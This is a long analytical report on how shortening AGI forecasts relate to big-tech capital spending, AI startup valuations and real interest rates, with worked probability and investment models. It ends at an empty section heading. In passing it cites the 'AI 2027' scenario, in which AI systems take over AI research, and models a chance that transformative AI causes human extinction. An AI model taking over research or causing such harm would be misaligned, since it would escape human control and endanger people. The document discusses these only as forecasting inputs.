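# What shorter AGI timelines changed: investment, government policy and the AI safety field

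## How AGI forecasts shortened, and how a forecast can change a decision

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2020 most forecasters who took the idea seriously expected AGI around the middle of the century or later. By the autumn of 2026 many researchers, company heads, investors and officials expected it within about ten years, and some expected something close to it in 2027. Over the same period, technology companies' spending on data centres and chips rose to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Governments set up bodies to test advanced AI models, and legislatures passed laws for the most powerful ones. People who work on AI safety changed what they worked on and how fast they worked.

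The shorter forecasts probably caused some of the new behaviour. But the models also became far better in those years, and the companies that sell them took in far more money. Either change could have influenced an investor or a minister who had never looked at a forecast.

### What the dates refer to

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) applied a much stricter definition. It requires a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional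 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that drastically and permanently changes growth, living standards or human survival. It need not arrive at the same time as AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

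Small changes in a question's wording can shift AGI forecasts more than years of technical progress do. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and others about "full automation of labor" (machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers). Although the two sound nearly the same, the median date in the group's 2023 survey was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

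A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People tend to give it as a single year, but it is a spread of probability over many dates. The year they quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The Forecasting Research Institute's result is usually quoted as "2050", but that date assumes that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly those views would reach an unconditional 50% only when the conditional chance is 62.5% (because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

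### How far the forecasts moved, and in which direction

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The longest public series comes from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who enters one. It has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and "general AI". The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the first requires one unified system to manage tasks such as doing the mathematics part of the SAT college entrance test from a picture and getting through all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner and to have the robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

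| Date of forecast | Median, "weakly general AI" | Median, "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023, after the release of GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Nearly all of the shortening in AGI forecasts happened by 2023. After that, the forecast dates moved in both directions. In August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. In June 2026 it was June 2028, and it then moved most of the way back.

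The passage of time accounts for most of that slippage, so it need not reflect a loss of confidence. In August 2025 the pooled forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% probability to dates before 9 January 2026. That date passed with the question still open. A forecaster who learned nothing else would remove that 25% and scale up the remaining probabilities proportionally. The new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, halfway in probability between the old median (April 2027) and the old upper quartile (June 2030). Linear interpolation puts it in November 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was a little earlier, so forecasters may have been slightly encouraged by what they saw.

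The AI Futures Project is the small group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, as Sarma and colleagues note. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. So the group was shortening its timelines during the first half of 2026, while the Metaculus crowd was lengthening its own.

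Forecasts shortened more sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Kokotajlo had until then given an even chance of this before 2029. The group's main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam disputes this picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that, in figures from inside OpenAI and Google, the real research tasks that AI completes are far shorter than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

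### What a nearer date does to a choice

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a research group can start a project that is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives, such as developing a method of checking AI systems that people will need by then. The chance that it finishes in time depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in each year. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If the median arrival date is *m* years away, the chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is then (1/2)^(*t*/*m*). A median of 2045 gives *m* = 19, and a median of 2031 gives *m* = 5.

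| Chance of finishing before AGI | 2045 median | 2031 median |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 93% | 76% |
| Ten-year project | 69% | 25% |

Moving the median forecast from 2045 to 2031 cuts the long project's expected value by nearly two thirds and the short one's by less than a fifth. If the long project would be worth twice as much on completion, it is the better choice under the 2045 median (2 × 0.69 against 0.93) and the worse one under the 2031 median (2 × 0.25 against 0.76). The change in forecast reverses the ranking without any new information about either project.

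A planner who treated the median as a fixed date would misjudge the project under both forecasts. A ten-year project ending in 2036 would seem certain to finish before AGI with a median of 2045 and certain not to with a median of 2031, but its chances of finishing first are 69% and 25%. These figures assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, which is crude, since many forecasters put little probability on the next year or two and more on the years after. The 25% doesn't depend much on that assumption. In the Metaculus forecast of 26 October 2026, the upper quartile for general AI was October 2036, which also gives a ten-year project begun in October 2026 a one in four chance of finishing first.

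Sarma and colleagues argue that, under the shortest credible timelines, many of the research programmes and institutions they recommend would not mature in time to be useful. They also write that a shift between 2027 and 2030 makes little operational difference. That seems right for a ministry that plans over decades, but it is wrong for a three-year project. Under the same rule, as of early 2026, such a project has a 25% chance of finishing in time if the median forecast is mid-2027 and a 63% chance if it is mid-2030.

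A nearer date for AGI leaves less time to act, and it also brings AGI's benefits or harms within the period for which people plan. For an investor who looks ten years ahead, the chance of AGI arriving within that period is 31% under the 2045 median and 75% under the 2031 median. More than twice as much of any value AGI would add to a chip factory or an AI company therefore counts in the investor's decision. Similarly, an official who would never plan for a danger expected in the 2050s may well plan for one that has an even chance of arriving within two parliaments.

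Fear that a rival will reach AGI first can also change a decision. A company or country that falls a year behind has time to catch up if AGI seems decades away, but perhaps not if it seems three years away. Sarma and colleagues observe that firms may spend heavily without having concluded that transformative AI is near, because falling behind a rival that achieved it would be catastrophic. In a hypothetical case, if coming second would lose a company $1 trillion, and spending $50 billion to keep pace would prevent that loss, the spending is worthwhile once the chance that the race is real passes 5%. A board could keep its median forecast at 2045, raise its estimate of the chance of an early arrival from 3% to 10%, and decide to spend the $50 billion. This kind of decision depends mainly on the probability of early arrival, which can rise while the median hardly moves.

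These pressures can push people who accept the same date in opposite directions. Lifland and colleagues responded to their 2027 forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause, but a company that believed the forecast might just as easily speed up. The choice also depends on what people want and what they can do. Because the spread of possible dates is wide, the blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

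### Belief and its rivals as an explanation

The effect of a belief is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the belief had stayed the same while everything else changed. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and it is easy to answer a simpler question instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws the distinction for election forecasts. People want to know whether a Democratic victory would make the economy worse, but a forecast of how the economy will fare if the Democrats win doesn't answer that. The forecast may be bad merely because voters turn to Democrats in bad times. Likewise, the fact that firms spent more in the years when timelines were short doesn't show that they would have spent less had timelines stayed the same.

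The two questions can have different answers mainly because better models and rising revenue affect decisions directly as well as through forecasts. A cloud company with more orders for AI services than it can fill has a reason to build data centres even if its directors expect AGI in 2080 or never. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the METR estimate prompted many people to shorten their timelines, but an investor could take the same estimate simply as news that Anthropic's products will improve quickly. Because better models affect decisions partly by changing when people expect AGI, a fair counterfactual has to let the models improve while keeping the expected date fixed. The months in which forecast dates moved later while models kept improving are useful because they help separate the two effects.

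A public forecast may not reflect what the forecaster believes, and the people who publicly give the nearest dates often have something to sell. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such a claim can attract capital and staff, but it may also be sincere. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18, while superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) had predicted much slower progress than occurred. That counts against dismissing the executives' dates as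 sales talk, though accurate forecasts can still be sales talk, and 18 months of progress cannot yet show that a date for AGI is right.

Whether a speaker sincerely believes an AGI forecast hardly changes its effect on other people, because an investor who trusts the claim will act on it either way. But a date announced for advantage should not change the speaker's own plans. Even $100 billion of spending may not show that a firm believes its forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms with the boldest timelines often have the largest investments, so the claims and the spending reinforce each other and neither is independent evidence for the other. A firm might also spend as much out of fear of a rival. Developers' claims can affect public forecasts too. Under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a "confident credible statement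 by its developers" can be enough to settle that the system exists.

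## Capital spending: how an expected arrival date enters an investment plan

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending on AI infrastructure. They are called hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and those for 2026 come mostly from the companies' own forecasts. The 2027 figure is the paper's estimate, based on contracts and leases that the companies have disclosed.

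| Year | Capex of the five companies | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast in June) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate in June) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The last column gives only a sense of scale, since the companies spend worldwide and some of the money goes to things like Amazon's warehouses. For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

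The June forecast for 2026 was too low. By late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Oracle plans another $92.5 billion in its financial year to May 2027 (*Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, 2026), which brings the total for the five to roughly $820 billion. For 2027, Amazon has promised "meaningfully more" and Alphabet a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion from the hyperscalers (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026), and UBS expects total AI capex of $1.4 trillion (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, 2026).

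Professional analysts did not foresee this increase in capital spending. According to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint (2026), they have raised their consensus estimates for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183% from their first estimates, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. They first expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion and now expect $301 billion. The smallest revision, for Microsoft, was 78%.

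Revisions that large could mean that orders came in faster than expected, or that executives came to expect more from AI. Changes in AGI forecasts don't easily explain the timing. Most of the shortening on Metaculus came by the end of 2023, when the five companies' capex was still flat, and spending doubled between 2025 and 2026 without any comparable move in the forecasts. If shorter timelines drove the spending, they did so after a long delay, or through people whose views the Metaculus forecasts don't reflect.

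### From a probability to a sum of money

Wachter and Wachter built a model to work backwards from what the companies spend to what they must expect. In it, the AI sector's output depends on its capital *K* and its productivity *z*:

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

Here α, which measures how much capital contributes to output, is 1/3. Each year there is a probability *p* that productivity jumps by a factor of e^ξ, so ξ is the logarithm of the jump. Companies have to choose next year's capital before they know whether the jump will come. They keep adding capital until the last dollar is expected to earn just what it costs to hold for a year, which is 25% for wear and obsolescence (δ) plus a required return of 15% (*r*). That gives the desired amount of capital:

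K* = z · (α · Ω(p) / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α)), where Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p · e^((1−α)ξ)

Desired capital is therefore proportional to current productivity and to Ω(p)^(1/(1−α)). Ω is the average of what capital would earn without a jump (set to 1) and with one, weighted by the probability companies assign to each. If they think a jump is impossible, Ω is 1 and their expectations don't raise desired capital.

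Suppose the jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, the figure the Wachters use. Then e^((1−α)ξ) is about 1.93. If companies believe there is an even chance of a jump next year, Ω is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.93 = 1.47, and 1.47 to the power of 1.5 is 1.78. A company with this belief wants 78% more capital than one that rules out a jump, even if both have the same technology and customers.

The effect on a single year's spending is larger still. In the Wachters' calculation, the change in belief raises desired capital from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If the companies could build instantly, they would spend $1,715 billion in the year their belief changed, about four times the $417 billion needed to replace worn-out equipment. Spending would then drop back unless a jump came, other good news arrived or the companies became even more optimistic.

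The *p* in this formula is the chance of a jump in the next year, so an expected date has to be converted into a yearly chance first. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, as in the earlier example of the research projects, a median of 2045 means a yearly chance of 3.6% and a median of 2031 means 12.9%. If AGI is a jump of 2.7 times, the formula gives 5% more capital under the 2045 median than with no expected jump, and 19% more under the 2031 median. Moving the date forward by 14 years therefore raises desired capital by only 13%. For the full 78% increase, a company would have to put the median one year away.

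The size of the expected jump in output matters as much as its date. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a future AI system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter translate into a 22-fold increase in the AI sector's output. With a jump of that size, moving the median arrival date from 2045 to 2031 raises desired capital by 86%. The date matters little to a company that expects AGI to be a somewhat better software product.

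### Why the high probability has to be temporary

Jumps in this model can happen again and again. With an even chance of a 2.7-fold jump every year, expected productivity grows by about 85% a year, while companies discount future earnings at only 15%. Each later year is then worth more today than the one before it, the total is infinite, and no amount of investment is too much. The sums stay finite only if *p* is below about 9%. Wachter and Wachter therefore set *p* at 50% for two years, 2028 and 2029, and at 4% after that. They get the 4% from the stock market, as the rate of jumps that would produce the long-run dividend growth implied by current share prices. (A single arrival of AGI, after which no more jumps were possible, would not cause this problem.)

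The 78% is not an estimate of how much belief has added to spending so far, because the high probability starts only in 2028. The Wachters attribute all the spending of 2024 to 2027 to a jump in productivity that has already happened. They start with a capital stock of $620 billion, the amount that $155 billion a year would just maintain if a quarter wore out annually. They then calculate that productivity must have risen 2.7 times to justify spending $2,452 billion over four years. Nearly half of that total is the estimate for 2027, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Colette Kress of the chip maker Nvidia forecast in August that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Using her figure raises the jump only to 2.9.

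Investment data alone can't distinguish a jump that has happened from one that companies merely expect. Companies would want the same amount of capital after a 1.9-fold jump, with an even chance of another that size next year, as after a 2.7-fold jump with no more expected. The Wachters concede that it is unrealistic to assume nobody anticipated the high probability before 2028, and that the past jump would be smaller if some of the spending was made in anticipation. How much smaller depends on what executives believed.

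The model's forecasts for growth depend on how many further jumps arrive during the two-year window.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row rests mainly on the investment data. The other two come from an assumed 50% chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents maximum uncertainty. In support, they cite the wide spread of AGI forecasts, including a Metaculus median of about 2028. The GDP range of 5 to 58 percentage points therefore partly reflects a forecast of AGI's arrival, so using it as evidence that AGI is near would be circular.

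In the moderate scenario, even after a jump of 2.7 times, the companies would need only $441 billion a year to maintain their capital, about 40% less than the June forecast for 2026. Most of today's spending goes toward catching up with the first jump, and it has to fall once that is done unless there is another jump.

### What long lead times do to a bet on a date

In the Wachters' basic model, a company orders capital one year and uses it the next. Real data centres take longer, and companies commit to them well before they open. Fitzgerald notes that Meta will start paying rent on a site in Texas in 2028 and on one in Louisiana in 2029. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some starting as late as its 2031 financial year. Alphabet's commitments to future purchases rose from $332 billion in March to $924 billion in September, and it had a further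 $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet started.

A company that orders capacity now for 2029 has to judge whether the jump will come by then, which makes its plans more sensitive to timelines. The table applies the Wachters' formula to capacity that opens after one year and after three, again assuming a single 2.7-fold jump.

| Median date of the jump | Capacity opens in one year | Capacity opens in three years |
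|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 4% chance of a jump by then; 5% more capital | 10% chance; 15% more capital |
| 2031 | 13% chance of a jump by then; 19% more capital | 34% chance; 51% more capital |

Moving the median AGI arrival date from 2045 to 2031 raises desired capital by 13% if new data centres take one year to add, and by 32% if they take three. A company that could add them in a few months could ignore most arguments about AGI dates and respond when demand appeared.

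A company that invests ahead of the jump loses more if the date is wrong. Under the 2031 median, there is a 66% chance that the new capacity opens before the jump, when the company has 50% more capital than current productivity justifies. Excess chips are especially expensive because they lose value quickly. At the Wachters' rates, $100 billion of chips that stand idle for a year cost the owner $40 billion: $25 billion in lost value and $15 billion in forgone returns. A second idle year costs another $30 billion. An owner who borrowed the money could fail even if the expected demand arrived in the third year. Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion to their spending.

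How bad the error is also depends on the useful life assumed for chips. The Wachters assume four years, while Alphabet assumes six for its servers and network equipment. On Alphabet's assumption, the first idle year would cost about $32 billion. Alphabet's data centres have useful lives of seven to 40 years, so they lose little value while idle. A company that expects AGI but isn't sure when should secure sites and power early and put off buying chips as long as it can.

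Microsoft has been moving the other way, toward short-lived assets such as chips. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that these made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex last quarter, up from 50% a year before. This looks more like filling existing orders than preparing for a distant date. Some of the change may reflect fewer new leases, since Microsoft's leases are mainly for data centres.

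Oracle's plan fits the Wachters' moderate scenario. The company expects capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). By then, it expects to fund its growth without outside money.

Long lead times also make it harder to infer what people believe in a given year from what they spend in it. Some spending in 2026 fulfils commitments made in 2024 or 2025, which companies can't easily withdraw if their timelines lengthen. Delays can also change spending for reasons unrelated to beliefs about AGI. Microsoft spent $45 billion last quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast because, it said, outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

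### Whether the companies are maximising value

Expected productivity can be inferred from spending only if the companies invest to raise their own value and are roughly right about how to do it. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies the jump in productivity that managers believe has happened. Managers can be wrong together, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Rivalry can also inflate total spending, because in a winner-take-all race each company may invest as if it will win.

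The Wachters test the second problem by treating each company as if it would be the sole survivor. The jump needed to justify its own spending is then 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't account for the spending. But the test cannot detect shared optimism, and it assumes expectations that cannot all be correct, since only one company can be the sole survivor. Spending could also understate what companies expect, if managers are cautious or companies hold back capacity to keep prices high.

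The best available account of how a company made one of these commitments comes from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that at the end of 2025 the company was about to commit $100–200 billion before it had seen the models the money was for. He asked Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang recalled that it was "not clear at all" and that he could promise nothing beyond a "vibe report" on his team's progress (NDTV, *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*). Susan Li, the finance chief, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026).

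A gamble can still maximise value if the payoff is large enough, and the Wachters' formula calculates how much to invest in it. But nobody at Meta describes estimating a probability, a size or a date, so the calculated jump of 2.5 times is far more precise than the judgement behind the spending.

Shareholders have doubts about this spending. Mint reports that Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plans in July. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Investors may be wrong, but even then the companies are not maximising value as their present owners judge it.

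### The reasons executives give, and the orders they already have

Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, defended his spending in October by calling AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He granted that it would be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, but said that "that's not the world that we live in". He is timing the spending to when customers will want the capacity. He expects the cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. His argument doesn't involve AGI. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company mentions superintelligence, found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

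In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described its aim as "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". But even Meta defends its spending on ordinary commercial grounds. It told investors that its assistant, Muse, is expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once revenue grows. If the improvement takes three years, Meta will have paid for the capacity too early, whether or not anybody has built AGI by then.

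The most direct objection to explaining capex by timelines is that customers have already ordered the capacity. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in signed orders in October, against planned spending of up to $600 billion this year. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and Microsoft Azure's grew by 48%. Jessica Wachter herself told Barron's that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth already shows that people will pay, and that the money now in data centres carries about the same risk that everyone accepts in the stock market. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

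This explains a good deal of the investment, particularly at Microsoft, the only one of the five still covering its capital spending from the cash its business generates. It explains much less at Meta, which relies on advertising and is not among the three companies with the $1.7 trillion backlog. The backlog is also revenue spread over several years, and it must pay for electricity and staff as well as chips. It is about 2.8 times this year's planned spending, and spending will be higher next year.

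A signed order also shifts the bet on AGI's arrival date from the cloud company to its customer. The Wachters base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on OpenAI's commitment to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's chips and on Anthropic's to secure up to five. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are among those who give the nearest dates for AGI. Amodei expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. If he orders capacity partly because of what he thinks AI will be able to do by then, his forecast affects Amazon's capex, even though Jassy never mentions it and might not share it. Oracle has gone furthest in passing the risk to customers, who on many of its large AI contracts pay in advance for the chips or supply their own.

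Even in a contract, it is therefore hard to separate sales from beliefs about AGI. The closest indication of what the spending now depends on is the set of conditions under which UBS would expect a turning point. Most are commercial: slower revenue growth at the AI companies, data centres running below capacity, cheaper AI that fails to attract enough extra use, or tighter finance. UBS would also expect one if ever larger investments stopped producing matching improvements in AI. A two-year delay in the expected arrival of AGI would meet none of these conditions if sales kept growing.

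## Company valuations and bond yields: what prices say investors believe

A few executives set the capital budgets of Amazon and Meta, but everyone who trades shares or bonds helps set their prices, including people with no interest in AI. Prices might therefore show how widely investors expect AGI and how soon. The evidence conflicts. At least one private company has a valuation that is hard to explain unless its investors take early AGI seriously, yet interest rates on government bonds are far below what standard theory predicts they would be if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

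### A price without sales

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In 2025 investors put about $2 billion into it at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its value in September 2024, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI then had about 20 employees and had said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. By April 2025 its valuation was $32 billion, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia took a substantial stake that SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within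 a year.

A simple model shows how the expected arrival date of AGI affects such a price. Suppose that SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it won the race to AGI and nothing if it lost. Suppose also that investors require a return of 15% a year, as in the Wachters' model of capital spending, and that AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving every year. A trillion dollars paid on AGI's arrival is worth *p*/(*p* + 0.15) trillion today. That is about $190 billion if the median date is 2045 and about $460 billion if it is 2031. At $32 billion, SSI is fairly priced if its chance of winning is 17% under the 2045 median, or 7% under the 2031 median.

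Bringing the median forward by 14 years therefore multiplies the value of such a company by 2.4. In the Wachters' formula, the same move raised a cloud company's desired capital by only 13%. But a 2.4-fold increase is too small to explain the sixfold rise in SSI's valuation in less than a year, and Metaculus forecasts weren't shortening at the time. Investors must have changed their minds about SSI's chances of success or the size of the payoff. JNS reports that Sutskever was the main reason venture capitalists invested.

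Nvidia's stake is weaker evidence of what investors believe. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised a total of $7 billion. According to Globes' Hebrew edition, Nvidia's share is about $5 billion, and that money probably returns to Nvidia through purchases of its chips. A supplier that expects to recover its money through sales can pay more than an outside investor would. The same report describes investors pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, so they seem unwilling to wait indefinitely for superintelligence.

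OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues, which makes it harder to infer from their valuations what investors believe about AGI. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in a year, according to the economist Basil Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). An investor who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects only a very successful software company could agree on a price for Anthropic. Despite OpenAI's revenue, investors had begun to question its valuation openly, according to an April 2026 *Financial Times* report cited by The Insider.

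Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible, then started an investment fund of the same name with a strategy based on that timeline. Even large profits would not show that the date was right, since companies that supply chips or electricity also gain from ordinary growth in AI sales.

### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

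A government bond pays the same whichever companies succeed, so its price depends on what people expect for the economy as a whole. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that short timelines should push up the real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect AGI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

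The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things now, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, a common benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so the calculation has to include probabilities. With γ = 1 (known as log utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Leaving out ρ, the one-year rate satisfies

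1/(1 + r) = average of 1/(1 + g)

If growth is certain to be 2%, the interest rate is 2%. If there is a 10% chance that next year's growth is 30% instead, a dollar next year is worth an average of 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30 = 0.959 dollars today, which gives a rate of 4.2%. The rate rises less than average growth, which goes from 2% to 4.8%, because people value an extra dollar least when they are rich.

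If the 10% chance is of extinction instead, the second term is zero and the rate rises to 13.3%. Over longer periods, the difference between the two outcomes nearly disappears. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, so an extra dollar would be worth almost as little as if everyone had died. In Chow and colleagues' model of the 30-year rate, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

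The expected date matters far more. The table gives the model's results as of the start of 2023, assuming a 15% chance that transformative AI causes extinction and an 85% chance that it brings 30% growth.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
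| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" AGI timelines of ten years or less.

Chow and colleagues argued that either short timelines were wrong, or investors were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. They estimated how much investors stood to lose in the second case. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and lost about 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose. A three-point rise would therefore cost their holders about $2 trillion, roughly half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. Chow and colleagues think professional traders would be unlikely to miss such a large opportunity for profit.

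By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, which Halperin called the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range. Even if AI caused the whole 1.15-point rise, the increase would correspond to only a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to the fight against inflation. He thinks AI companies' borrowing for data centres has probably raised rates too, an effect that would occur whatever lenders believed about AGI.

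Low interest rates are evidence against explosive growth or extinction within a few decades, but only indirect evidence against AGI. In late 2026, a median forecast of 2031 is a five-year timeline, which in the model would raise interest rates by about 13 percentage points. But the model assumes that growth jumps to 30% as soon as AGI arrives. Halperin concedes that growth of 5%, which would be exceptionally fast by modern standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Low rates are therefore consistent with AGI arriving in 2030 and being adopted slowly.

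The theory's claim about extinction has less evidence behind it than its claim about growth. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on real rates and existential risk, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education where a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show how bond markets price a risk that threatens everyone at once.

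### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

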